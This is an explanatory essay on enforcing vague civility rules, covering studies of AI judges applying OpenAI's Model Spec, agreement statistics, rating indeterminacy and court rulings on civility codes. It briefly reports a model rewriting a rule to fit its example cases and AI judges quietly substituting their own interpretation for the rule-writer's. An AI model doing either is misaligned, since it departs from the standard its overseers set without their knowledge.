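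Several of the revisions also made the rule easier to satisfy. A soup recipe clearly complies with a rule against promoting torture, but it is hard to say whether it "discourages and opposes" torture, as the original rule required. Changing the duty into a prohibition settles every conversation that has nothing to do with torture, which is most of them. He and colleagues asked seven people whether the meaning had changed and kept only revisions that most of them considered substantially the same. Many readers would probably accept the change to the torture rule, but a newspaper might care more about the difference between "show respect for officials" and "do not insult officials". A reader who asks when the council next meets has obeyed the prohibition but hasn't obviously shown respect.

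Without the reward for staying close to the original, the revisions sometimes strayed far from the rule's purpose. One revision of the rule about long-term risks to humanity required every response to include an original "song or rhyme" that teaches positive behaviors. Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a rhyme, but the revised rule has little to do with those risks. The smaller model was given a few difficult conversations as examples and seems to have written a rule to fit them.

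A person can prevent this by deciding the difficult cases before a model rewrites the rule. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on tutoring transcripts in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*. Two experts had met weekly for six months to label transcripts and improve a codebook. When six models applied the codebook, their combined labels matched the experts' agreed labels 57.8 percent of the time.

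The researchers then returned to the experts' earliest codebook and had the six models apply it to 6,595 new utterances. They picked cases where the models strongly disagreed and asked experts to label them and explain their labels. A model used the explanations to revise the codebook, and accuracy reached 64.9 percent after only a few more hours of the experts' time. When experts answered general questions about the rules without seeing the transcripts, the best result was 60.5 percent. Two automatic methods that revised the codebook without expert labels did worse than the unrevised codebook.

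The accuracies are modest, and tutoring is very different from incivility. But the experts who wrote the six-month codebook also labeled the test data, and models reading that codebook still matched their labels less than 60 percent of the time. Much of what the experts had learned from their weekly discussions evidently didn't reach the models through the text. Disagreement between models helped the researchers find which rulings were missing, but the models couldn't supply them on their own.

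### Agreement about the wrong thing

A codebook's writer can always get better agreement by choosing something easier to judge. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of counting a keyword. Any two people can do this identically, but the count usually captures little of what a researcher means by a concept. If the newspaper defined a comment as uncivil when it contains any of 40 listed words, raters would agree almost perfectly, but they would all label the councillor comment civil because it contains no swearing or abusive words.

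Cisco's first harassment document had a less obvious version of this fault. It excluded political criticism of public figures from its definition of harassment. On the HarmBench conversations, labels based on it missed 26 of the roughly 40 that people considered harassment. Seventeen of the 26 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four human annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. The document improved over several revisions, but the later version still missed 48 percent of the cases that people flagged.

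Looking for disagreements between models may not reveal such a fault, because if every model follows a bad exclusion in the document, the models agree and nobody reviews the case. The human annotators who labelled these conversations were supposed to apply the same document, so their unanimous "mistakes" were useful evidence that something was wrong with it. Berlin and Swanda attribute many of the annotators' departures from the text to their relying on intuition instead of the written rule. That may be right about piracy, but the annotators' intuition about defamed politicians seems better than the rule.

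Even when a model's labels match those of human raters, it may not be following the written definition. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the model could be relying on other cues. For example, it may have learned in training what people usually call uncivil. The newspaper could test this by temporarily adding an arbitrary exception to the definition, such as allowing insults in comments about sport. If the model still flags those insults, it isn't applying the definition it was given.

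The newspaper also needs descriptive labels to find out whether the rule captures what readers mean by incivility. Ross and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind. For each tweet, they counted how many people in one group called it hate speech under Twitter's definition and how many in the other group called it hate speech in their own opinion. The correlation was 0.895, so the two groups ranked the tweets similarly. But a strong correlation doesn't rule out a difference in strictness. If a rule leads 30 percent more raters to object to every comment, the ranking stays the same while many more comments get hidden.

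The newspaper should therefore compare the verdicts reached under its rule with readers' own judgments. Suppose trained coders and an AI judge both apply the rule and agree on 98 of the 100 comments that the site has hidden. The editor then shows the same 100 comments to a varied group of readers, without the rule, and most of them find 40 of the comments civil. More drafting might get the coders and the judge to agree on the last two comments, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement with readers over the 40. The editor could still keep the rule, perhaps because it protects people whom most readers overlook. If so, the editor should tell the writers of those 40 comments which house rule they broke, without claiming that the comments were uncivil by a standard that readers share.

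## When AI judges apply a vague rule, do they agree with each other and with people?

AI judges from different companies often reach different verdicts under the same written rules, and a single judge's verdict may change with the number of rules it reads at once. AI judges can also agree with one another about as well as people do while applying a standard that people don't share.

### Three judges and OpenAI's Model Spec

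OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its AI models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for weak points in it using more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another. In one of them, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. A model will struggle to both do as the user asks and give sound business advice.

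The researchers then had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge how OpenAI's models responded to such requests. Each judge read the whole Model Spec, a request and a response, reasoned about possible violations, and called the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Across 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1 percent as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5 percent and Gemini 36.5 percent.

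Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 percent of responses, averaging about 72 percent. Since the average judge flagged 40 percent of responses, the agreement expected by chance is 0.40² + 0.60², or 52 percent. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42. The junior annotator in the meme study reached about the same level of agreement with the experts, and Krippendorff would reject data this unreliable.

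Claude's greater strictness explains only part of the disagreement. Claude flagged 12.6 percentage points more responses than o3, but the two judges disagreed on 32.5 percent of responses. Claude alone must therefore have flagged about 22.5 percent of responses, and o3 alone about 10 percent. Making Claude more lenient would not have removed the disagreements over responses that only o3 flagged.

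In one disputed case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, which conflicted with the family's beliefs, but still prepared the children for college. The OpenAI model wrote a detailed outline that omitted both topics and mentioned the value of a well-rounded education. The judge o3 found this compliant because the request was permissible and the outline contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude found it non-compliant because the Model Spec calls for factual accuracy and evidence-based information, and the outline deliberately omitted two well-established theories.

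Both judges understood the request and the response. They disagreed about whether "accurate" means saying nothing false or also means leaving out nothing important, and the Model Spec's wording did not settle this. A newspaper would have the same problem with a rule against misleading comments. In another case, Claude was more lenient and accepted a simplified example of how banks assess loans, while o3 objected that the response gave financial advice without a disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the Model Spec rather than oversights.

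Some disagreement between judges may still be random. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), AI judges rated each response ten times, and at least one in five ratings differed from that judge's most common score for the response. Those judges scored responses on a scale, which leaves more room for variation than choosing between compliant and non-compliant. A newspaper can measure how much its own judge varies by running it several times on the same comments, just as it would have human raters label a sample twice.

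The requests were also deliberately hard, so the three judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones. But an editor needs a judge mainly for hard cases, like the comment about the councillor.

When judges disagree this much, the rule for combining their verdicts can change a study's results. Zhang and colleagues measured how often all five of the OpenAI models they tested failed the Model Spec on the same request, which would suggest a fault in the document. Among the requests on which the models' responses differed most, the rate was 9.7 percent when a response counted as a failure only if a majority of judges flagged it, and 49.4 percent when one judge's flag was enough.

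### The same rule on its own and in a list

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge a chatbot's reply to a user who asked whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The chatbot said it is generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. The judge found a violation when it considered only a rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when it considered a whole set that included that one.

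Liao and colleagues call this multi-rule inconsistency. To measure it, they count a verdict of "violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. If breaking any one rule breaks the set, a consistent judge should satisfy:

verdict on the whole set = highest verdict on any single rule

Liao and colleagues tested six judges on 500 exchanges, using 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec. They measured the inconsistency rate, which is the share of exchanges on which the two sides differ. The rate was roughly 10 to 30 percent with two rules and 40 to 80 percent with all 57.

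Much of this increase could come from checking more rules, because false alarms accumulate even when a judge reads each rule quite well. Suppose a judge checks 57 rules one at a time and, for each rule, wrongly reports a violation 2 percent of the time. If these errors are independent, the judge will report at least one violation in 68 percent of harmless exchanges (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). If it then reads all the rules together and correctly finds no violation, the measure will count it as inconsistent.

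However, the judges' verdicts on individual rules changed between the two settings. The change was statistically significant for 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the judge, and the judges were almost always more lenient when given the full set. Many of the largest changes concerned style, such as a rule to be warm. But the judges also became more lenient about some rules that OpenAI ranks highest, including one about trying to prevent imminent harm in the real world.

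The judges were interpreting the individual rules differently in the two settings, rather than failing to add up their own findings. When they had to give a verdict on every rule before an overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the others.

It is less clear which interpretation is better, because Liao and colleagues measured inconsistency without comparing the verdicts with correct answers. A judge that considers a single rule may look too hard for a violation, and a judge with 57 rules may skim. It can also be reasonable to read a rule more leniently because of the rules around it. Liao and colleagues point out that lawyers read a statute as a whole and try to make its provisions compatible, but that legal texts usually settle conflicts between rules openly, for example by ranking federal law above state law. An AI judge may settle these conflicts without anyone noticing.

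Of the three remedies tested, the least resource-intensive was to make the judge work through every rule before deciding. This reduced inconsistency for three of the six judges but increased it for two others.

The second remedy was to train a judge, the open model Gemma-4-31B, to make its verdict on the whole set of rules match its verdicts on single rules. Its inconsistency rate on new exchanges fell from 70.9 to 37.5 percent. Liao and colleagues had to choose which kind of verdict to keep, and they note that they could equally have trained the single-rule verdicts to match the verdict on the whole set.

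The third remedy was to revise the rules without changing the judge. One program searched for exchanges that the rules did not clearly settle, and another rewrote the rules to settle them. The two most promising sets of revised rules removed the inconsistency on 17.8 and 21.4 percent of exchanges and introduced inconsistency on about 4 percent. Both sets included new rules that ranked the other rules and created exemptions.

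The newspaper could use a ranking like this. It might have one rule against insults and another that protects harsh criticism of officials. A judge given only the first rule would probably flag the councillor comment, but might excuse it if given both. Unless the editor writes down which rule takes priority, the judge will decide, and its decision may change after the editor adds an unrelated rule about advertising.

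### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Suppose the editor fixes the rules and three AI judges now agree on nearly every comment. They may be right, but they may also share a mistake, because developers train most language models on similar text and in similar ways.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing AI judges with people. Its main data are 1,182 chatbot answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Telugu. None of this data concerns incivility. Three people and five AI judges scored each answer for linguistic acceptability, hallucinations (made-up claims) and task quality, meaning whether the answer met requirements a rater could check. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters, which is 1 if their scores rise and fall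 together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| What raters scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

If judges and people applied the same standard with equal care, the three figures in each row would be about the same. For linguistic acceptability, judges agreed with each other as well as people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58 percent as well as two people did. The first column alone doesn't show this gap. For task quality, a judge and a person agreed much better, at 88 percent of the level between two people.

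The same pattern could appear in a comment section. If all the AI judges assess incivility mainly by swearing and most readers assess it mainly by contempt, members of each group will agree with one another, but the two groups will agree only when a comment contains both or neither.

Adding more AI judges helps only up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how closely the average score of several judges followed the average score of two people. For linguistic acceptability, the correlation, converted from the angles they report, is about 0.25 for one judge and 0.38 for all five together. They estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40, while one additional person reaches 0.43.

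A large panel of AI judges therefore comes close to matching a single person, which may be good enough for some uses. But adding people helps much more. If further people agreed with one another as well as the original three did, the average score of five people would correlate at about 0.62 with the average of the other two. As with panels of people, averaging can't remove a standard that the judges share. Using models from several companies may not help either, since the most similar pairs of judges on a separate set of health questions came from different companies.

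These results may not carry over to incivility in English. The difference between agreement among judges and agreement with people was large in Bengali but almost disappeared in Telugu, so it can depend heavily on the language. Judges that know a language less well might also make similar mistakes, which would lower their agreement with people even if both had the same view of quality. The encouraging result for checkable requirements comes from a single kind of rating. Still, the newspaper can use the study's approach as a simple test. Before trusting a unanimous panel of judges, it should have several people and several judges label the same comments, then compare agreement among the people, among the judges, and between the two groups.

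### When more than one label is reasonable

Developers usually test an AI judge by counting how often it matches people's gold labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that raters normally have to choose one label even if they find two reasonable. People and AI judges may make that choice differently, so the test partly measures how they choose between labels they find reasonable.

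Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters for a response set, which contains every label they consider reasonable. Suppose ten readers rate the councillor comment. Three would accept only "uncivil", three would accept only "civil", and four would accept either. If they have to choose, those four give the writer the benefit of the doubt and say "civil". The newspaper is considering two AI judges, and it collects ten forced-choice labels and ten response sets from each on the same comment.

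| | Accept only "uncivil" | Accept only "civil" | Accept both | Choose "uncivil" if forced | Accept "uncivil" at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten readers | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Judge A, ten runs | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge B, ten runs | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

In the usual test, Judge A looks perfect because it chooses "uncivil" exactly as often as the readers do. Judge B looks poor because it breaks ties the other way, even though its assessment of the comment is identical to theirs.

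Suppose the newspaper collapses a comment if at least half of its readers would accept the label "uncivil". Seven of the ten readers accept it, so the site should collapse this comment. Judge B would collapse it, but Judge A would wrongly leave it open. If the newspaper instead collapsed comments only when fewer than half of readers would accept the label "civil", both judges would correctly leave this one open.

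Forced choices can't reveal such a problem, because different sets of opinions can produce the same votes. Three votes for "uncivil" and seven for "civil" could come from ten readers with firm views, or from ten who all find both labels reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues compared the two kinds of test using nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, the judges selected by the usual test performed 31 percent worse than those selected using response sets. Because the existing human labels were all forced choices, the researchers had to assume how often people who chose one label would also have accepted the other, and they tried a range of values.

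An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gives more detail on when the usual test fails. If people rarely find both labels reasonable, judges selected with a test that compares the full spread of votes, not just the majority label, are almost as good as those selected with response sets. The test does clearly worse once about 20 to 30 percent of the people who choose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. This figure varied greatly among the AI judges, from 10 to 53 percent when they rated the fluency of summaries, so two judges with similar opinions could give quite different forced answers.

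A newspaper can avoid much of the trouble by adding a third label, "could be either", and telling raters exactly when to use it. If it already has thousands of forced choices, it doesn't have to collect them all again. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, 100 items labelled both ways were enough to estimate how to convert one kind of answer into the other, and the resulting test worked almost as well as one with complete response sets. The conversion assumes that all raters break ties in a similar way, but they may not if one group always sides with the writer and another with the target.

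### How disputed items can flatter a judge

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found that two statistical effects can make AI judges seem, as they do in some studies, to outdo people on the items that people dispute. They reanalyzed software engineering ratings in which people had scored code summaries, code readability, and commit messages, which are programmers' notes about their changes.

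The first effect comes from pooling people's ratings. Researchers often treat the median of several people's ratings as the correct answer, then compare how well an AI judge agrees with that median to how well the people agree with one another. This favors the judge because individual errors partly cancel out in a median, making it steadier and easier to match than a single person's rating.

Six people rated how well each commit message explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages that divided them most, their agreement with each other (alpha) was only 0.40, while the AI model GPT-4 agreed with their median at 0.63. To give people the same advantage, He et al. compared each person with the median of the other five. This raised the human alpha to 0.57, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 was still slightly ahead on these messages when compared directly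 with individual raters.

Mukherjee and colleagues show that averaging people's ratings can reverse a result. On task quality, their AI judges had a correlation of 0.418 with individual people, below the 0.474 between two people. Comparing the judges with the average of all three people's ratings would have raised the correlation to 0.519 and made the judges seem better than human raters.

The second effect comes from selecting items because people disagreed about them. Suppose an editor collects the comments that one reader, Ann, called civil and another, Ben, called uncivil, or the reverse. Ann and Ben agree on none of these comments. But a third reader, an AI judge or a coin flip will match exactly one of them on each comment, and so will average 50 percent agreement with the two.

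He and colleagues checked for this by putting a person in the AI judge's place. On the code summaries that divided people most, GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than the human raters at judging whether a summary covered the important content. But when the researchers picked the contested summaries using only two raters' disagreement, the third rater outperformed those two by even more than GPT-4-turbo did. GPT-4-turbo's lead is therefore weak evidence of its quality as a judge.

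Across all items, people agreed with each other more than with the best AI judge from each original study, though for code readability the difference could be due to chance. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the older judges. The two effects are statistical and would distort a study of incivility in the same way, even though programmers' notes are very different from political insults.

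A single agreement score also doesn't show which items raters disagree on. For the reasons behind code changes, the six raters' overall alpha was 0.69, which many researchers would tolerate. But the raters all agreed on about a fifth of the messages, while their alpha on another half was 0.40. He and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for items on which people mostly agree and items on which they don't, and testing a person in the same way as the AI judge.

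### Asking a judge how people would split

Developers can train a classifier to predict how raters will split over a comment. An editor with an AI judge could just ask it, "What share of our readers would call this comment uncivil?"

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well models predict the share of people who make a given judgment. They used posts that people had labelled for hate speech or emotion, and pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared for helpfulness. For each item, they measured the difference between the predicted share and the real one. If 40 percent of people called a post hateful and the model predicted 10 percent, it was off by 30 points.

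Reasoning could help by leading a model to consider how different people might see a post. It could also hurt, because developers train many reasoning models on problems with one correct answer, such as mathematics. Ni and colleagues compared such models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with ordinary chat models built on the same base models.

On a random sample of items, the reasoning models came closer to the real split among raters in 62 percent of comparisons. On the items that divided people most, where between a third and a half of raters had chosen the less popular label, they came closer in only 18 percent, and reasoning for longer didn't clearly help. But telling an ordinary chat model to think step by step improved its predictions for these items in 70 percent of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Training on questions with a single correct answer may lead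 a model to treat every question as if it had one.

These percentages show how often one kind of model won, but not by how much. Ni and colleagues tested only one family of reasoning models, and developers may have trained later models differently. The newspaper would have to test its own judge, preferably on comments its readers have already labelled.

The wording of the question mattered more than the kind of model. Ni and colleagues compared two methods: asking the model directly for a percentage, and asking it ten times for its best guess at the usual label, then counting the answers. On the most divisive items, asking directly gave the better prediction in 98 percent of comparisons. This makes sense because repeated answers mostly show how sure the model is of its own verdict. A model could call the councillor comment uncivil all ten times and still, if asked directly, predict that many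 readers would disagree.

### Must every enforcer settle on one reading?

Even a judge that predicts a 60–40 split will usually have to give one verdict. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion and argument through which people normally work out what such terms mean. They apply the phrase to vague terms as well as ambiguous ones.

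For example, an Iowa law prohibited school library books that depict "sex acts". In 2023, a school district there asked ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having staff review each book. Someone applying the law has to decide, for instance, whether a brief mention counts as a depiction. If ChatGPT answers only yes or no, the district may adopt an interpretation without knowing that it had a choice.

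Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe several ways this can do harm. Giving every case a definite label hides the borderline ones. The model's own criteria can replace those of the person who asked, while the answer looks neutral. Other people may then reuse the model's labels as correct answers, and a classifier trained on them inherits an interpretation that no editor chose.

They also argue that ambiguity can be useful. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has defended some vagueness in traffic rules because it keeps drivers attentive. There is evidence that removing some road markings and signals can reduce speeds and accidents, because drivers have to watch one another and work out what is safe. Similarly, a general request to be civil might make commenters think about the people they are addressing, while a precise list of banned words would only make them check the list. The comparison is imperfect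 because drivers can see how others react, whereas a commenter whose post is blocked by an automatic filter learns very little about what other readers think.

One could object that enforcement always requires someone to choose an interpretation. A moderator can't leave half of a comment up, and a court has to decide its cases even when the law is unclear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose an interpretation to be useful, and object only when the choice leads to harms like these. But they give three reasons for treating a language model's choice differently from a person's.

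Their first reason is scale. Language models are cheap and always available, so a single model's habits can affect an enormous number of decisions. If an AI judge has an odd way of handling sarcasm, it affects every comment on the site, not just the ones a single moderator would handle. But scale can also be an advantage. Three moderators may apply three different standards, so the outcome for a writer depends on who is on duty. If an AI judge gives stable answers, it applies the same standard to everyone, and the editor can correct a bad reading in one place.

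Gur-Arieh and colleagues also argue that people tend to treat a model's confident answer as final, but are more likely to discuss another person's opinion. In moderation, this matters much more if the newspaper's AI judge hides comments automatically than if it passes doubtful ones to an editor.

Their third reason is that institutions usually settle meanings through recognizable procedures, with reasons people can examine and decisions they can appeal. This seems the most important difference, but using a language model doesn't cause it. A newspaper whose human moderators hid comments without giving reasons would have the same fault, and one that uses an AI judge can still explain its rule and let commenters appeal.

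The reply therefore justifies giving each comment a single verdict, but it doesn't justify letting the judge choose the standard or throwing away the evidence of disagreement.

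## How have courts and human moderators enforced civility rules?

In two cases, American courts stopped public bodies from punishing people for incivility, mainly because rude speech can be valuable and only partly because "civil" is vague. Canada's Supreme Court accepted a flexible civility standard for lawyers but cleared the lawyer whom a disciplinary panel had punished under it.

### Rules, standards and vagueness

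Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle most questions in advance, from standards, which leave much of the decision to whoever enforces them afterwards. "Each speaker has three minutes" is a rule, and "speakers must be courteous" is a standard. Anyone with a clock can apply the three-minute rule, but it will sometimes cut off a speaker just before an important point. A chair applying the courtesy standard can take provocation into account, but another chair might decide differently, and speakers can't be sure what to avoid.

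Many specifications fall between rules and standards. A ban on 40 listed words is a rule, and "be civil" is a standard. A codebook with definitions and examples is a standard that its author has partly turned into rules.

In the United States, a court can strike down a law as void for vagueness if ordinary people would have to guess what it forbids. The two grounds are fair notice, meaning that people should be able to find out before they act what will get them punished, and the risk of arbitrary enforcement. Under a ban on "improper remarks", for example, the chair of a meeting could silence critics and spare friends, and nobody could point to words in the ban that the chair had misapplied. Courts are especially wary of vague laws about speech, because cautious people will avoid saying things that are allowed.

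A law can also be overbroad, meaning that it forbids a substantial amount of speech that the constitution protects. "Nobody may criticize the council" is clear but overbroad. Unlike vagueness, overbreadth can't be fixed by clearer wording alone, because the law has to forbid less.

### A town that required courtesy

In 2018, Louise Barron spoke during the public comment session of a board meeting in Southborough, Massachusetts. The town's policy required remarks to be "respectful and courteous, free of rude, personal or slanderous remarks". Barron said the town was spending "like drunken sailors" and that the board had broken the state's open meeting law. The Attorney General had already found dozens of violations. Daniel Kolenda, the chair of the meeting, accused Barron of slander and said he would stop the session. Barron called him "a Hitler". According to her complaint, he then shouted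 "You're disgusting!" and threatened to have her escorted out.

In *Barron v. Kolenda* (2023), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts struck down the policy. WBUR (2023) reported that the ruling was unanimous. The court relied on the state constitution, which protects people's right to assemble and seek redress "in an orderly and peaceable manner". John Adams drafted that provision with help from his cousin Samuel, and the court observed that the assemblies of their time had not been respectful or courteous towards the king. A town can therefore set time limits and remove people who disrupt other speakers, but it can't require residents to be polite about its officials.

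The policy also violated the state's guarantee of free speech. To apply it, an official had to examine what a speaker had said, so the town needed to show that the policy served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. The court found that the policy met neither requirement. It also favored one viewpoint, because residents could lavishly praise the board but not harshly criticize it.

In a footnote, the court considered the milder case of an official asking both sides of a tax debate to be courteous to each other. This would still be unconstitutional, but it wouldn't favor either side. A newspaper could use the same distinction. A ban on rudeness about officials restricts their critics more than their supporters, while a rule about how commenters treat one another affects both groups more equally.

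Vagueness played only a small part in the decision. Near the end, the court called the policy "so overbroad, so vague, and so subject to manipulation" that no part of it could be saved. The events at the meeting show how easily an official could misuse it. Before Barron compared him to Hitler, Kolenda accused her of slander for saying that the board had broken the law, although nobody disputed that it had. He was also one of the officials she was criticizing. The policy required board members to be courteous too, but it made the chair responsible for keeping order, and Kolenda, who was chairing the meeting, was himself shouting.

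A precise list of forbidden insults would have given Barron better notice, but the policy would still have been invalid because it would have protected town officials from harsh criticism.

### A university that told students to be civil

The California State University system expected its students "to be civil to one another". At an anti-terrorism rally in October 2006, members of the College Republicans at San Francisco State University stepped on paper flags of Hamas and Hezbollah. Both flags contained the word "Allah". A student complained of incivility. A university official opened an investigation, then sent the case to a formal hearing. In March 2007, a panel of students and staff dismissed the complaint.

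The College Republicans sued anyway, and in *College Republicans at San Francisco State University v. Reed* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily barred the university from enforcing the civility requirement. The university argued that it was only expressing a hope, but students could reasonably expect punishment because the standards containing the requirement mentioned "consequences" and the official had cited incivility as one of two grounds for the investigation. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *San Francisco State University Civility Code Temporarily Enjoined* (2007), the judge said that a university may hope for civility but may not punish students who lack it.

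The judge decided the case on overbreadth and said there was no need to rule on vagueness. The opinion explains that a regulation is overbroad if it forbids substantially more than the government may lawfully forbid.

Much of the speech between the two spheres was the kind the Constitution protects most strongly. People speaking about politics or religion often want their audience to feel how strongly they care, and calm language may not convey this. The judge thought few people would have noticed a timid statement of concern about terrorism, whereas the flags started a debate. The objection would remain even if everyone agreed that stepping on the flags was uncivil.

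The vagueness of "civil" still made the problem worse. The judge called the word "broad and elastic" and criticized the university for not even trying to define it. Students who feared punishment would avoid more speech than the university meant to forbid, and those with unpopular opinions had the most to fear.

The conduct code did include a clause stating that nothing in it could conflict with a state law protecting students' free speech. The judge found this almost useless, because students can't be expected to work out what the First Amendment protects when judges find it difficult. A newspaper that added "this rule does not apply to legitimate criticism" to its civility rule would have the same problem, because someone writing about a councillor would still have to guess which criticism the editors consider legitimate.

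The court let the university keep its ban on "intimidation" and "harassment", although both words are also vague, on the condition that it be read narrowly. The words appeared as examples under a ban on conduct that "threatens or endangers the health or safety of any person", and the judge read the ban as covering only intimidation and harassment that did so. The surrounding text made this narrow reading natural, but nothing similar limited the word "civil".

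The university later agreed in a settlement to give up the power to punish incivility. Egelko (2008) reported in *S.F. State GOP group wins free-speech case* that the settlement ended the threat of discipline for 417,000 students on 23 campuses.

### A flexible test for lawyers

Joseph Groia defended a mining executive against charges arising from the collapse of Bre-X, a company whose supposed gold discovery was a fraud. During the trial, which began in 2000, Groia repeatedly accused the prosecutors of misconduct, often sarcastically. He argued, for instance, that they were using "a conviction filter" and thwarting his attempts to get his client a fair trial. The court acquitted his client. The Law Society of Upper Canada, which regulated lawyers in Ontario, then brought a case against Groia under its conduct rules, which required lawyers to be "courteous, civil, and act in good faith".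 Its appeal panel suspended him for a month and ordered him to pay $200,000 in costs.

In *Groia v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada approved the general approach of the Law Society's appeal panel but reversed its decision. The majority wrote that a rigid definition of punishable incivility was "neither attainable nor desirable", because lawyers' situations vary too much. But it also warned against a test that is too open-ended, because cautious lawyers would hold back arguments that deserved a hearing. A reasonably precise standard also guides the tribunals that apply it.

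The panel tried to strike this balance by listing factors and explaining how each one counts. The list is open-ended, and the weight of each factor varies from case to case.

| Factor | General guidance | How the majority applied it to Groia |
|---|---|---|
| What the lawyer said | Attacks on an opponent's integrity need good faith and a reasonable basis | He was sincere and had facts to support him, though he misunderstood the law |
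| Manner and frequency | Repeated or demeaning attacks are worse than one outburst | He made many accusations, partly because the law on abuse of process was still developing |
| The trial judge's reaction | It matters whether the judge stepped in and how the lawyer responded | The judge told him to stop only on the 57th day, and he largely did |

The judges disagreed most about what counts as a "reasonable basis". Groia wrongly believed that prosecutors had to introduce all authentic, relevant documents themselves, and he took their failure to do so as a sign of unfairness. The majority held that he had a reasonable basis because the facts would have justified his accusations if he had been right about the law. The three dissenting judges thought the panel was entitled to ask whether his view of the law was reasonable too. Otherwise, they argued, lawyers could escape punishment for baseless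 accusations because they were incompetent.

According to Law360 Canada's *SCC rules Groia not guilty*, eight of the nine judges expressly endorsed the flexible approach, but the court split six to three over the result. Most of the judges were deciding whether the panel's finding was reasonable, not whether they would have made it themselves, so the split isn't quite comparable to disagreement among coders. The dissenters accused the majority of reweighing the evidence. Still, judges who accepted the same factors and had the same record disagreed about what one phrase in the test required.

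The newspaper's editors could have the same disagreement about the comment "The councillor either can't read a budget or hopes we can't." Suppose the commenter knows that the councillor withheld some figures before a vote, and wrongly believes that councillors must publish all of them. The accusation of dishonesty then rests on true facts and a mistaken view of the rules. The Canadian majority's reasoning would favor leaving the comment up, while the dissenters' would allow an editor to hide it if the mistake was unreasonable. A codebook that excuses accusations "supported by evidence" doesn't settle whether a mistake about the rules matters.

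The case also shows that an enforcer can call something uncivil without punishing it. Two Ontario judges who reviewed the trial while it was under way criticized Groia severely, and one called his conduct "appallingly unrestrained". The Supreme Court's majority held that professional misconduct requires more than "a few ill-chosen, sarcastic, or even nasty comments", though it did not say that he had behaved well. It also held that accusing someone of wrongdoing often requires strong language. A newspaper could likewise judge a comment uncivil and still leave it up.

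### The case for civility norms

Massaro and Stryker agree that the constitution prevents the American government from imposing civility on political speech in public places. They defend other efforts to promote civility. People pick up expectations about behaviour from families, colleagues and clubs, and these informal norms sometimes influence them more than the law does. The First Amendment doesn't stop anyone from encouraging such norms, and it doesn't apply to private organizations. Our newspaper could therefore adopt Southborough's policy word for word, although the objections to it would still be worth considering.

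Even public bodies have more freedom to enforce civility in what Massaro and Stryker call bounded settings, such as schools, courthouses and government workplaces. The judge in the San Francisco case similarly noted that high schools may punish vulgar speech that universities have to tolerate, partly because high school students are children whom the law requires to attend. *Groia* also fits this argument, although it is a foreign case, because a trial has a specific purpose that constant personal attacks can defeat. A public comment session also has limits on time and topic, but its purpose is to let residents complain.

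Massaro and Stryker argue that whether "civil" is too vague to enforce depends on the context. American courts have allowed regulators to restrict "indecent" language on the radio at certain hours, and have allowed an arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. Vagueness alone therefore doesn't always defeat a standard in court, but these rulings aren't evidence that people can apply one consistently. Refusing someone a grant is also less severe than punishing them for speaking.

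Massaro and Stryker also cite an experiment in which researchers wrote civil and uncivil political advertisements, and people rated how civil they were. On average, people rated the civil ones 1.5 points higher on a civility scale. This is good evidence that the public and the researchers have broadly similar ideas of civility. But people can still disagree a lot about a particular advertisement, even when the average ratings match the researchers' labels, and a moderator has to decide about individual comments.

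Their strongest argument is that leaving speech unregulated also harms free speech, because fewer opinions get heard if abuse drives people out of a discussion. They concede that civility norms can silence people too, since those who set the norms may treat their own class's manners as the standard for everyone. Both effects could occur on the same site, and a newspaper could look for them by checking who stops commenting after receiving abuse and who stops after a comment is removed.

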